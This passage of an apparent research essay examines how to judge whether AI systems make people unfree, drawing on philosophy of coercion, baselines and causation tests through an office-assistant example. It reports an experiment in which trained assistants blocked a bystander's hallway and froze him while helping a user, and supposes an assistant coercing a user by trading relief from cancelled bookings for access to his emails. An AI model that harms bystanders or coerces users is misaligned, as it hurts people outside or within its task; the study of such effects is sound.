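- In two versions it had a body and moved around the grid. It could push and pull adjacent boxes in one, and only push them in the other.
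- In two versions it had no body and could move any box. In one of these it could also freeze the bystander for four steps.

The researchers trained assistants with four objectives, none of which required knowing what either person wanted. The objectives were the user's effective empowerment, the variance of the places where the user might end up, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of those states, which measures how unpredictable the user's destination is.

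In one layout, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocked the hallway the bystander needed. It could have pulled the box back afterwards but never did. Yang and colleagues note that moving aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more often as training went on, although its objective did not include him.

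Trained assistants disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of environments, depending on the conditions. These figures shouldn't be read as estimates for homes or offices, because the program that generated the random layouts put boxes next to the user and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. As a result, the user typically had much to gain and the bystander had much to lose. Yang and colleagues also say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time.

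When Yang and colleagues moved the goals and keys in the hallway layout to make 110 variants, the assistant trained on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106, so conflicting goals were not the cause. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it prevented the assistant from blocking the way with the box.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. In the 106 variants, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward than with an assistant that empowered only the user, but the user earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues doubt that the method would work well with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take. Adding the two scores also doesn't guarantee any one person's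 empowerment, since the assistant could still reduce the bystander's by one bit if that raised the user's by two.

### How much depends on the random assistant

In their main comparisons, Yang and colleagues use a random assistant, which they label "no assistance", as the baseline. They do not try another baseline to see whether the percentages change.

For the 110 variants, Yang and colleagues made a slightly different comparison, between empowerment in the first five rounds of training and in the last five. They counted a case as disempowerment if the user's empowerment rose while the bystander's fell. The baseline is therefore the same assistant before it had learned much. It probably behaved almost randomly at first, but it was already learning during the first five rounds.

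Measuring empowerment also involves random behaviour. To estimate a person's influence from a given state, the program has them take a first action and then lets everyone, including the assistant, move at random. It repeats this for each possible first action and calculates how much knowing the first action helps predict where the person ends up. Every first action gets equal weight, so a person doesn't score zero just because they always go to the same place.

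But the estimate leaves out how the trained assistant would respond. Suppose one assistant would block the hallway whenever the bystander approached it, and another would let him through. While he stands elsewhere and the hallway is clear, he gets the same score with either. A measure of his freedom should distinguish them, because only the first would stop him if he tried to leave.

Using an idle assistant as the baseline instead of a random one would not change the verdict in the hallway layout, because the box would have stayed where it was and the bystander could have got out. It would make the freezing look more serious, since an idle assistant never freezes anyone and a random one occasionally does. The verdict would change for a bystander who started out trapped behind a box, because only the random assistant might free him by accident.

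The finding that helping one person can take options from another therefore doesn't depend on using a random assistant, though the percentages may well. It would be useful to repeat the experiments with an idle assistant, and with one that gives the user the same help while taking as few options as possible from the bystander. The second comparison would show how much of the bystander's loss was avoidable.

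### Better on average and worse for some

A system can be better overall than the person or system it is compared with and still leave particular people worse off. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose AI finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do. The AI misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have found it. The family compares what happened with what would have happened if a doctor had examined this patient. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

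Suppose that among 1,000 patients with tumours, doctors would find 850 of the tumours and the system would find 900. The system might miss 40 that doctors would have found, and find 90 that they would have missed. Replacing the doctors would then catch 50 more tumours overall, but the families of up to 40 patients could truthfully say that a doctor would have done better.

Richens and colleagues keep these gains and losses separate. In simplified form, they define the harm of an action a, compared with a default ā, as

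$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U(\bar a) - U(a))\big]$$

U is how well off the person is. Because of the max, a gain to one patient can't cancel a loss to another. If finding a tumour counts as 1 and missing it as 0, the average harm in the hospital is 0.04 and the average benefit is 0.09. Richens and colleagues prove that the benefit minus the harm always equals the overall difference, which here is 0.05.

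Similarly, the assistant may give most of the staff more choice of rooms than the receptionist did, while Owen has less. His case is harder to check than the patient's because a doctor can read the same scan again, whereas the receptionist would have to decide again about a room when she may already know who complained.

### "Someone else would have done it"

A supplier can make almost any system look harmless by choosing a bad enough reference. If the assistant shuts Owen out of one room and the reference would have shut him out of three, the comparison counts this as a gain of two rooms. Mathematical guarantees can have the same problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that rewards corrected by its method do not lead an optimal AI to do worse than the reference policy, but this guarantee allows poor behaviour if the reference policy is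 poor.

People sometimes excuse an action by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Richens and colleagues discuss an example in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so a simple comparison of the two outcomes implies that Alice did him no harm.

The usual reply is that such a comparison measures the effect of choosing Alice over Eve, not what Alice did to Bob. This reply succeeds for claims about unfreedom, because Kramer's definition sets aside prevention by anyone, including both Alice and Eve.

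Owen could likewise use the large room if neither the assistant nor any replacement kept him out. He would be unfree to use it whichever system the office had bought, but in fact the assistant's booking keeps him out.

Richens and colleagues reach a similar result by holding Eve's behaviour fixed. Eve robbed nobody, so they ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob and Eve had still robbed nobody. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice's robbery harmed him. In the office example, the same method imagines that the assistant made no booking and no rival stepped in, which is again the inaction baseline.

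Richens and colleagues don't hold the other person's behaviour fixed in every case. Suppose Alice steals one dollar from Bob, and this prevents Eve from stealing two. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot save him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal structure, but they count only the theft as harm in the relevant sense. Their reason is that Alice shot Bob because of what Eve would otherwise have done.

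That distinction helps in judging the supplier's excuse. The assistant booked the large room because Marta asked for a room, not to protect Owen from a worse system, so the existence of a worse system is no defence of the booking. It could be a defence of management's decision to install the assistant, if head office was about to impose a system that would have locked the whole floor. Management would need evidence of that plan, such as a letter from head office or a signed order for the other system.

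Comparing with a respectable reference can also miss real harm. Beckers and colleagues object that if harm means doing worse than a default action, nobody who takes the default action can cause harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes the recommended medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor followed the guidelines, so a comparison with the guidelines shows no harm, although the medicine plainly hurt the patient. Similarly, an assistant that copied the receptionist perfectly would never count as making anyone less free, even on days when it locked people out as she would have.

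Richens and colleagues answer that the way to judge whether the medicine hurt the patient is to compare it with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues prefer a default level of welfare to a default action. On their account, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level instead of a better one. An office might set the level at one quiet room for every client meeting. Owen still has the small room, so the assistant's booking would not count as harming him.

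Richens and colleagues object to fixed levels using the example of a lottery winner who loses half the prize to a thief. The winner is still rich, but the thief has surely done some harm. Likewise, someone with forty rooms to choose from could lose ten and remain far above any reasonable minimum. An evaluator can use a minimum to check whether a person has enough options left, but needs a comparison to find out whether the AI took any away.

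## Comparing with what should have been done

Suppose a draught blows the door of the small room shut while Owen is inside. The door opens only from the corridor or at a signal from the assistant, which watches the room through a camera and sends no signal for two hours. The assistant did not shut the door, and Owen would have been just as stuck if it had been idle all day, so he has lost nothing compared with inaction. He can still complain that the assistant could and should have let him out.

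Philosophers have argued about the same situation with people in place of the assistant. In Schmidt's Closed Door case, adapted from David Miller, the wind shuts a man in his room while the janitor who should be checking the door is away on a private errand. In Trapped Boy, a rock rolls in front of a cave beside a busy street, trapping a boy inside. The passers-by can see and hear him, and they know that any of them could free him by stepping onto a button one pace to the right. Nobody does, and he stays there for weeks. No one has acted against the man or the boy, but Schmidt thinks it natural to call both unfree.

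The normative baseline is the comparison that fits such complaints:

$$s'_t = s_t^{\pi_{\text{ought}}}$$

π_ought is the policy that the AI or its makers should have followed. The formula has the same form as for a reference policy, but the evaluator chooses the policy by asking what someone owed Owen. Suppose the office requires the assistant to check every room on the hour, and the door blew shut at twenty past two. Owen is worse off than he should have been only from three o'clock, when the next check was due, because nobody had failed him before then.

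### Whether omissions count

Many philosophers who define unfreedom by what others cause do not count omissions at all. *On Freedom and Constraints* (Brookes 2025) reports Kramer's reason, which is that counting them would put no limit on the things people are unfree to do. If humanity had the resources to send people to Mars but used them for other things, everyone on Earth would be unfree to go to Mars. Schmidt rejects Kramer's account but makes the same point. He says society could build him a golden castle if it pooled everything it had, but it would be absurd to say that society makes him unfree by declining to build it.

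Felix Oppenheim distinguishes between preventing an action and failing to enable it, and finds no unfreedom when the janitor merely stays away. Ronen Shnayderman argues for the same limit, using the example of a man on a desert island who is close to starving because he cannot climb coconut trees. A newcomer arrives who can climb them but won't, because he is allergic to coconuts and does not care about the man. The trees and the man's abilities have not changed, so Shnayderman concludes that the refusal can't have turned the man's inability into an unfreedom.

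An AI system is often in the newcomer's position. It can do things for people that nobody could do for them before, and it can fail to do any of them. If every such failure counted as making someone unfree, a more capable model would make its users unfree in more ways than a weaker one, even if it did more for them.

Brookes finds Shnayderman's conclusion implausible because the newcomer's presence plainly changes the man's circumstances. He would count omissions as sources of unfreedom, then decide which of them call for a remedy. That keeps the first step simple, but the evaluator would have to report that the assistant makes Owen unfree in thousands of ways, and then use another test to pick out the locked door.

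Brookes also retells a story by Peter Morriss in which a boulder has trapped someone in a cave and a passing farmer asks how it got there. The farmer has read Kramer and believes in preventing unfreedom but not mere inability, so he walks on. The story makes the distinction look callous. A defender of Kramer can answer that the farmer is mistaken about his duties, because he ought to help whether or not the trapped person counts as unfree. This is a good answer, but it leaves open whether breaching such a duty can itself make someone unfree.

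### Nozick's slave case

Comparing a person's situation with what morality requires is best known from the theory of coercion. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" started a debate in which most accounts compare the victim's position with a baseline, according to Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008). A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Nozick distinguished two possible baselines: the course of events that people normally expect and the course that morality requires.

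The two baselines usually give the same result. A robber's demand is a threat by either standard, because people neither expect a stranger to shoot them for keeping their money nor think it permissible. The results differ in Nozick's slave case. An owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unconnected with anything the slave does. One day he says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, since the slave can escape a beating he would otherwise get, but it is a threat compared with what morality requires, since the owner should not be beating him or owning him.

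Nozick chose between the baselines by asking which course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses another of Nozick's examples, in which a dealer who has always sold an addict his dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. We may suppose that morality requires the dealer to supply nothing. But the addict prefers the usual sale, so that is the baseline and the new demand is a threat.

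An AI office assistant could make a proposal like the slave owner's. Suppose a fault has made it cancel Owen's bookings every morning for months. It now says it won't cancel tomorrow's if he lets it read his emails to clients. Judged against the normal course of events, this is an offer. The longer such a fault lasts, the more it becomes part of what normally happens, so a comparison with the past increasingly treats relief from it as a favour.

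### Replies to the moral baseline

Zimmerman agrees that something about the slave owner's proposal is coercive but thinks Nozick gives the wrong explanation. Coercion seems wrong because it undermines freedom. If the proposal is coercive because the owner is breaking a prior obligation, the explanation appeals to the slave's rights rather than to freedom. Nozick also needs a second explanation for cases in which he uses the normal course of events as the baseline, because those cases involve no prior wrong.

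In Zimmerman's alternative, the baseline is always morally neutral and the slave owner is making a genuine offer. An offer is still coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer to start from a different, feasible situation and the person making the offer actively prevents him from being in it. The slave would much prefer not to be a slave, and the owner keeps him one. The owner would lose a great deal by freeing him, but that does not make freedom infeasible, because Zimmerman counts such losses against feasibility only for someone who merely fails to help.

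Two cases involving factory owners on an island illustrate the prevention condition. In the first, an owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job, with starvation as the alternative. In the second, the owner of the island's only other factory gets to the beach first and makes the same offer, having had no part in the kidnapping. Both owners exploit the man, but Zimmerman holds that only the kidnapper coerces him. By the same reasoning, an assistant coerces Owen if it cancels his bookings and then offers him help in exchange for the emails, whereas a rival service that finds him without a room and asks for the same emails only exploits him.

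Joel Feinberg drops the prevention condition. In Kiener's example, a millionaire offers to pay for treatment that would save a poor woman's child, on the condition that she has sex with him. Feinberg counts the offer as coercive although the millionaire did nothing to put her in that position. Even if Feinberg is right, it would not follow that the millionaire had made her unfree before making the offer.

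Garnett's *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018) gives the better example in support of a moral baseline. A private pharmacist sells a customer urgently needed medicine for $50, a fair and affordable price. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to hand out the same medicine free, demands a $50 kickback for it. Both customers face the same choice, but only the second could reasonably claim the money back on the ground that he was coerced into paying. The difference seems to be that the second customer had a right to the medicine.

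Zimmerman might say that the corrupt pharmacist prevents the customer from getting the public's medicine, whereas the private one merely declines to give away his own. But that distinction depends on who has a right to the medicine. Zimmerman meets the same difficulty in a case where somebody takes a car from a man who needs it for work and offers to return it if he does a disagreeable task. This is clearly coercive if the man owned the car. If he had stolen it years earlier and the rightful owner has taken it back, Zimmerman admits that he isn't sure. In these cases, as with the meeting rooms, it is hard to tell "preventing" from "not giving" without some view of who is entitled to what.

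### Three accounts of when leaving an obstacle is unfreedom

#### Miller's obligations

Miller counts an obstacle as a constraint on someone's freedom if another person imposed it intentionally or negligently, or had an obligation to remove it. The obligation need only be pro tanto, meaning that it keeps some weight even when a more important consideration overrides it. A janitor who abandoned his round to fight a fire would still have made the man trapped behind the door unfree, though nobody would blame the janitor. For Miller, to call someone unfree is to say that the obstacle needs a justification, which can sometimes be given.

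He worked this out using several versions of the closed-door case, which Brookes quotes. Someone who shuts the door without looking inside makes the occupant unfree, because he was negligent. If he checks the room properly but misses a man hiding in a cupboard, he does not make the man unfree. A busy passer-by also doesn't make the occupant unfree by ignoring a call for help at half past six, if he knows that the person responsible for checking the rooms is due at seven. Oppenheim disagrees about the cupboard case because whoever closed the door caused the confinement, however careful he was.

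The account suits AI systems in one respect, since they seldom set out to confine anyone. In *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, Hindriks (2016) also prefers moral responsibility to intention as the test, arguing that responsibility best captures the relation between freedom and respect. People can disrespect someone by being indifferent to their situation as well as by trying to obstruct them.

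#### Kristjánsson's request for a justification

Kristjánsson (1996), in *Social Freedom*, calls his theory the responsibility view. He thought Miller's appeal to obligations was either wrong or trivial, and replaced it with the question of what one may ask of people. On the definition Brookes quotes, someone is responsible for leaving an obstacle in place when it is appropriate to ask them to justify doing so. This is appropriate when there is an objective and minimally plausible reason why a normal, reasonable person could have been expected to remove the obstacle, even if other reasons easily override that one.

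This is a weaker standard than an obligation. One can presumably ask the busy passer-by why she did not stop, even if "I knew he would be out by seven" is a good answer. On Kristjánsson's account, she would then have made the man unfree for half an hour and been justified in doing so.

#### Schmidt's distributive account

Schmidt wants a test that does not depend on a whole theory of what people owe one another, so he considers only how freedom is distributed among them. On his test, an obstacle constrains a person's freedom only if it is pro tanto wrong for someone to impose it or leave it in place, because doing so results in a worse distribution of freedom. Whether it is wrong depends on the evidence available to whoever imposes the obstacle or leaves it in place. He adds that nothing special about the case may cancel the wrongness, which leaves room for the view that deserved punishment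 is not wrong even pro tanto.

Schmidt's definition uses freedom to define unfreedom, but it avoids circularity because he equates freedom with ability. One can therefore first work out how much overall freedom each person has and compare distributions, and only then ask whether anyone's inability is an unfreedom.

How good a distribution is depends partly on total freedom and partly on fairness. Leaving one person with almost no freedom to give others a little more would be worse, even if the total rose. But strict equality would also be a mistake. If two people could have either 5 freedoms each or 1,000 and 1,005, nobody should choose the equal distribution. Schmidt also limits the account so that nobody has to make an unreasonable sacrifice to improve the distribution.

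That limit protects people more than AI systems. A passer-by may have somewhere to be, and a rescuer may be in danger. An assistant that sends a signal to a door gives up nothing, as far as anyone knows, and can signal a hundred doors at once. The account would therefore count more of an AI's omissions than of a person's, unless helping one user takes something from another or burdens whoever runs the system.

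The condition about evidence causes more trouble. The camera may show that Owen is stuck even though nobody has looked at the picture. If only people's evidence counts, nobody could have foreseen that he would still be there at four, so nobody has made him unfree. An evaluator can avoid this result by considering what the designers knew, since they had evidence that doors sometimes blow shut and could easily have added an alert.

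### Testing the accounts

In Boulder, a rock traps an explorer in a cave. The next day someone drives past in a heavy vehicle that could move it, with no way of knowing that anyone is inside. In Terrorist, the state imprisons a man who would otherwise abduct many people. Applied to these cases and the earlier ones, the three accounts give roughly the following verdicts:

| Case | Miller | Kristjánsson | Schmidt |
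|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Door | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Trapped Boy | Unfree, if passers-by ought to help | Unfree | Unfree |
| Golden castle | Depends on what people owe one another | Unclear | Merely unable |
| Boulder | Merely unable | Merely unable | Merely unable |
| Terrorist | Unfree, perhaps justly | Unfree, perhaps justly | Merely unable |

The accounts agree on Boulder because what a person could know matters to some extent in each. Miller excuses the man who missed someone in a cupboard, and would presumably excuse the driver too. Kristjánsson asks what one could expect of a reasonable person. On Schmidt's account, the explorer is neither free nor unfree to leave.

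The golden castle example is harder for Miller to handle than it first appears. Living in a golden castle might make Schmidt happier, which is a moral reason, though a very weak one, to give him one. If every such reason created a pro tanto obligation, Miller would have to say that society makes Schmidt unfree by not giving him a castle. Miller needs a narrower idea of obligation, but he leaves this to one's wider theory of justice. Kristjánsson's requirement that the reason be minimally plausible does not clearly help, because pleasure is a plausible kind of reason. One could require the whole case for building the castle to be plausible, but Schmidt objects that this does little more than restate our intuitions about particular cases. On his own account, lacking the castle does not make him unfree, because building it would take too many freedoms from everyone else.

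On Terrorist, by contrast, this account is at a disadvantage. Schmidt has to say that the imprisoned man is not unfree to leave his cell, because imprisoning him leaves a better distribution of freedom than letting him abduct people. Suppose the assistant shuts Owen in a room because it correctly predicts that he would otherwise shut in five colleagues. Everyone normally has ten options, and a person who is shut in has two. Confining Owen leaves the six of them with 52 options in total, while leaving him alone would leave them with 20. Confining him is also fairer, since only one person ends up badly off. On this account, the assistant hasn't made Owen unfree, even though it locked him in on purpose.

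Schmidt replies that milder measures, such as house arrest, often give a better distribution than prison, in which case the prisoner is unfree after all. Similarly, if the assistant could have protected the five colleagues by removing Owen's access to the door controls, locking him in would make him unfree. For cases where nothing milder would work, Schmidt points out that "not unfree" doesn't mean "free", and that the terrorist still has very little freedom. He also thinks the terrorist has weakened his claim to more freedom by planning the abductions.

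The replies narrow the problem but do not remove it. Miller can say that the assistant made Owen unfree and was right to do so. An evaluator needs to be able to say the same about an AI, because asking whether it was justified in locking someone up assumes that it did lock them up.

### When disputes about justice become disputes about freedom

The main objection to all these comparisons is that people who disagree about what should have happened will disagree about who is unfree. Schmidt raises this objection against Miller. A libertarian, who believes that people have strong property rights and few duties to help one another, will deny that anyone makes a poor person unfree by leaving him poor. An egalitarian who agrees with the libertarian about every fact of the poor person's situation may still say that others have failed in their duty to him and so have made him unfree.

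Zimmerman describes how this affects an old argument about wages, in which socialists and defenders of the free market dispute whether employers coerce workers whose only alternative is starvation. Both sides thought they were arguing about freedom, and that the answer would count for or against capitalism. But if people must settle whether employers act within their rights before they can settle whether there is coercion, the answer comes too late to help them judge capitalism.

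In *Liberty and justice*, Bader sets out a stronger version of the view, which he finds in Nozick's political philosophy. On this version, a person is unfree to do something only if she has the right to do it and someone prevents her in a way that violates her rights. A thief stopped by a guard has lost no liberty, because he never had the right to take the goods. Bader points out that one cannot then use liberty to argue for a theory of justice, since the definition of liberty already assumes that theory. Suppose the assistant refuses all bookings by contractors, and they say that this makes them unfree to use the rooms. Management can answer that contractors have no right to the rooms and so are not unfree, even though the contractors were citing their unfreedom as a reason to give them that right.

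Miller's account relies less on a theory of justice. Someone barred the contractors intentionally, which is enough to make them unfree whatever their rights are. The account needs a theory of justice only for obstacles that nobody imposed intentionally or negligently, such as a door that blew shut. Miller also separates whether a rule makes people unfree from whether it is justified, so both sides can agree that it does while still arguing about whether it should. He accepts that the remaining disagreement is real.

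Schmidt replies by narrowing the disagreement. His account asks people to compare only distributions of freedom, setting aside property, desert and happiness. Writers as far apart as Kant, Mill, Rawls and the libertarian Jan Narveson would all refuse to increase total freedom by imposing great burdens on a few. They would still disagree about how much fairness matters, and Schmidt doesn't claim that everybody must agree with his account for it to be correct. Narrowing the disagreement helps with the golden castle, where almost any view of fair distribution gives the same answer, but it helps less when the assistant has to choose whose door to open first.

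Garnett and Bader both suggest that people use one word for two purposes. One is to say that someone has wronged a person, which depends on rights. The other is to say that a person's life goes worse because of how others control or limit it, which can be true even if nobody has violated a right. Garnett gives the example of a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the usual price, to a buyer who did not make him poor. The buyer may have violated no right, yet many people think the seller was coerced. In Owen's case, an evaluator can report how many options he had while the door was shut and, separately, whether anyone broke a duty to let him out.

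Some of the duties that apply to an AI system are written down. A contract may promise hourly checks, or a law may require an emergency exit. An evaluator who uses these duties as the baseline doesn't have to settle on a theory of justice. But written duties can be bad. If the office rules exclude contractors and an assistant follows those rules exactly, the evaluator will find that no contractor has lost any freedom. And a supplier that wrote the terms of service chose its own baseline, which may promise very little.

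### What happens by default

Krakovna, who uses the baseline to filter out effects the AI did not cause, has explained that it describes what happens by default and is not meant to show what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually requires human judgements about each environment, and researchers who design impact measures generally try not to rely on such judgements.

A reader felt that killing someone by doing nothing was different from merely doing nothing while someone dies. Krakovna replied that impact measures make no such distinction. If nobody ever deploys an AI and a person dies, the death is not part of the AI's impact. She thought the feeling came partly from the word "killing", which already implies that someone is responsible.

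Her answer is reasonable for a penalty. A designer wants a robot to leave the sushi alone, and a robot that had to prevent everything that ought not to happen would need a complete list of its duties before it could do even a simple task. The same filter can be too coarse for judging whether an assistant has made someone unfree, because it treats an assistant whose job is to check the doors the same as one that has nothing to do with them.

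A default baseline can still detect some omissions. Suppose a caretaker checked the rooms every hour until the assistant took over. He would have let Owen out at three if nobody had switched the assistant on, but not if it were on and idle, so only the first reading of the inaction baseline shows a loss. In an office that never had a caretaker, neither reading shows a loss, and the assistant would be answerable for the omission only if it had a duty to check the doors.

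### Maximising human power without a baseline

A designer can avoid choosing between these baselines by telling the AI to give people as much power as possible. The objective that Heitzig and Potham propose contains no baseline. It combines each person's individual power into a figure for everyone:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

I_h is the power of person h in bits, and ξ sets how much more the losses of weaker people count. The AI combines the values of P over future times into a long-term score, L, and tends to choose actions that lead to a higher L.

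Suppose Owen could previously use four places if the assistant did its best for him, but can now use only three. The assistant or a colleague may have locked the door to the fourth, or the wind may have blown it shut. If the assistant can open the door equally well in each case and the future is otherwise the same, Owen's power is the same in all three, because one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires a person's ability to attain a goal to depend only on the probabilities of what will happen from now on.

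The AI's choice rule has the same symmetry. If the outcomes are certain, an action whose result scores one bit higher on L is 2^β times as likely, where β sets how strictly the AI maximises. With β = 5, an assistant would be 32 times as likely to open a door as to leave it shut if opening it raised the score by one bit, and 32 times as likely to leave a door open as to lock it if locking it lowered the score by one bit. Doing nothing is one of the available actions, so the rule does not treat a failure to help as less serious than a harm of the same size. It would treat Zimmerman's two factory owners alike if each could take the man back to the mainland.

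The objective does distinguish between people. If ξ = 1, and Owen has 2 bits of power and Marta has 4, then P is −log₂(1/4 + 1/16), or about 1.68. If Owen loses a bit, P falls to 0.83, but if Marta loses a bit, it falls only to 1.42. The assistant has more reason to prevent Owen's loss because he starts with less power.

This can work well as a guide to action, and it would get Owen out of the small room. But if the best the AI could have done is also the baseline for judging whether it made someone unfree, the AI would count as having taken away every option it could have provided and didn't, such as an open terrace or a lift home.

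The same baseline can also miss an option that the AI actually took away. Suppose instead that Owen has 4 bits and Marta has 2, and the assistant moves some of his rooms to her, leaving each with 3 bits. With ξ = 1, P rises from about 1.68 to 2. If the assistant could not have done better, its shortfall is zero, even though Owen has lost rooms he would have kept if the assistant had left them alone.

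## Constraints the AI did not cause and constraints with several causes

Suppose Owen breaks his leg through nobody's fault and has to stay at home for six weeks. In the second week, the assistant notices that he hasn't used his badge and cancels it. He couldn't have come to the office that week anyway, so he has lost nothing compared with a week in which the assistant did nothing, the receptionist took its place, or the assistant did everything it should. But he is now locked out of the office as well, and it would be odd to omit that from an account of his freedom.

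### Two obstacles in a row

Huseynli discusses a similar case. Matteo moves to an island in the middle of the Pacific and destroys his boat, which was his only way to leave. The Peruvian government then builds a wall around Peru and declares that nobody may enter. Huseynli thinks that before the wall, Matteo was free to enter Peru but unable to, and that the wall also makes him unfree to enter.

Kramer would call Matteo merely unable both before and after, because he could not reach Peru even if the wall came down. Schmidt also counts a person as unfree only if they would otherwise be able to act.

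Huseynli says that Carter and Steiner seem to agree with him. His best evidence is a footnote about a prisoner who paralyses herself. Carter and Steiner hold that she is still unfree to leave, because the prison was enough to keep her in before and would be enough again if she recovered. They do not discuss someone who, like Matteo, was already unable to do something before anyone put an obstacle in the way.

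Schmidt requires the ability because a prisoner would otherwise have infinitely many unfreedoms. He would be unfree to jump to the Moon or fly around Venus, for example, since his cell would stop him if he were able to. Carter and Steiner consider only actions that the laws of physics allow, which excludes the jump but leaves a great many others.

Huseynli's view also requires us to imagine the person with an ability he lacks, and it isn't always clear which ability to imagine. Huseynli notes that a three-metre wall stops only people who cannot climb it. The Peruvian wall would stop Matteo if he had a rowing boat but not if he had a helicopter. Owen's case is easier because we would naturally imagine that his leg has healed.

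### When the first obstacle goes away

After six weeks Owen's leg heals, and he finds that the office door won't open. On Huseynli's account, he has been unfree to enter since the second week. On Kramer's account, he was unable to enter but not unfree while he was ill, and he became unfree on the day he recovered, although nobody did anything to him that day.

The disagreement shrinks once we specify when Owen would enter the office. Broken legs usually heal, so in the second week he was still free to enter it in the seventh week, and he lost that freedom as soon as the assistant cancelled his badge. Kramer can accept this, since he also allows that a person can be free now to do something later. Carter and Steiner give the example of Black, whom Green has imprisoned for life. Black is too weak to force apart the bars on his window, but nothing stops him from exercising in his cell. If he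 could become strong enough by a certain date, he is already free to leave on that date. The two camps therefore disagree only about obstacles that last as long as the AI's restriction, such as Matteo's if no boat ever comes.

An evaluator can easily miss this kind of restriction. Owen is at home in the second week with or without his badge, so the badge makes no difference yet, and in the seventh week the assistant takes no new action to evaluate. An evaluator who compares outcomes with and without each action will therefore find a loss only by predicting what happens after Owen recovers.

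Kramer's measure of overall freedom shows how a prisoner who paralyses himself can come out freer. In simplified form, it is

$$\frac{F^2}{F+U}$$

Here F is the number of things a person is free to do and U the number he is unfree to do. The formula leaves out mere inabilities. Huseynli gives the prisoner 100 freedoms and 900 unfreedoms, for a score of 100²/1,000 = 10. The injury turns 875 of the unfreedoms into mere inabilities, which raises his score to 100²/125 = 80.

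The example assumes that the injury leaves all 100 of his remaining freedoms intact, which is unlikely. But his score would still rise if the injury reduced them to 30, from 10 to 30²/55, or about 16. He would have to lose nearly four-fifths of the 100 before his score fell below 10.

If he recovered, the score would drop back, as though getting well had made him less free. An auditor using the formula could find that an assistant's restrictions did the least damage among people who were too ill to run into them. It would be safer to list such restrictions separately and note when each would begin to matter.

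### Three systems and one door

The first obstacle may also come from other people, or from another AI. *Freedom, Power, and Success* (Braham 2004) describes a society of four people in which *a* can do a certain thing only if at least two of the other three consent. All three refuse. If *b* alone had consented, *a* would still have been one consent short, and the same is true of *c* and *d*, so by the but-for test none of them prevented her.

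This is awkward for Carter's definitions, under which a person is unfree if some other agent prevents her and free if none does. No single agent prevents a, so she would count as free to do something she cannot do. Braham's solution is to count a person as unfree to do something if some set of other agents prevents it, whether or not its members planned to act together.

Now suppose Owen wants to bring a client to the office on Saturday. Three AI systems, each from a different supplier, can flag the visit: the booking assistant, a security system and a program that controls the heating. The front door locks if at least two of them flag it, and all three do. Each supplier can rerun Saturday with its own system idle and show that the door would still have locked. All three results would be correct, and someone who read them together might conclude that no AI had kept Owen out.

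The evaluator can avoid this mistake by choosing a baseline in which all three systems are idle. The door opens in that baseline, so the systems together kept it shut. But she may also want to know whether each system contributed.

### The NESS test

For that, many legal theorists use the NESS test, whose name stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, set out its conditions. An event is a cause of a result if it belongs to some set of events such that

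- every event in the set happened,
- together they were enough to produce the result, and
- the set would not have been enough without the event in question.

The objections from the booking assistant and the security system were together enough to lock the door, and neither was enough alone, so the booking assistant's objection was a cause. The other pairs show that the security system's and the heating program's objections were causes too.

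Braham and van Hees use the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when any two could have managed it. All three count as having rescued him under the NESS test, but none of them do under the but-for test.

The NESS test also helps when one cause acts before another can. In an example that Huseynli retells, someone shoots a man who was about to drink poisoned tea. He would have died anyway, so by the but-for test the shot did not cause his death. By the NESS test it did, because the shot happened and was enough to kill him in the circumstances. Huseynli says the test also makes the poisoner a cause of the death, but that looks like a mistake, because every event in the sufficient set must have happened and the man never drank the tea.

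Similarly, if the sales team would have taken the large room within minutes had the assistant not booked it, the assistant's booking still caused Owen's exclusion on Thursday, because the sales team never actually booked the room. But Owen would have lost the room even without the assistant. An evaluator should report both facts, because Owen may want to know who shut him out and management may want to know whether replacing the assistant would help.

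Kramer points out that the choice of test makes no difference for his purposes, because he sets aside everyone else's actions all together. The choice matters when we ask which of those actions made Owen unfree.

The case is different if one of the causes is natural. In another of Kramer's examples, Albert is in a cave and his enemy Theodore pushes a boulder across the entrance. At the same moment, a gust of wind strong enough to move the boulder by itself blows against it. By the NESS test, Theodore's push is a cause of Albert's confinement. But Albert would have been stuck even without the push, so Kramer calls him merely unable to leave rather than unfree to leave. This is hard to accept, since Theodore trapped him on purpose.

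### Objecting and failing to approve

The Saturday example depends on how the door works. Suppose it stays locked unless two of the three systems approve, as in Braham's original case, and none does. An idle system then has the same effect as a hostile one, so Owen would be locked out even if all three were idle. Kramer and Huseynli count only actions as sources of unfreedom, so in their view the systems have not made him unfree by withholding approval.

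However, someone did act by installing a door that stays shut by default. If nobody had installed the door controls and their three systems, Owen could have walked in. An evaluator looking for the cause should therefore read the lock's settings as well as the three systems' logs. Otherwise, a supplier could turn every refusal into an omission by changing one default.

### Dividing a result into shares

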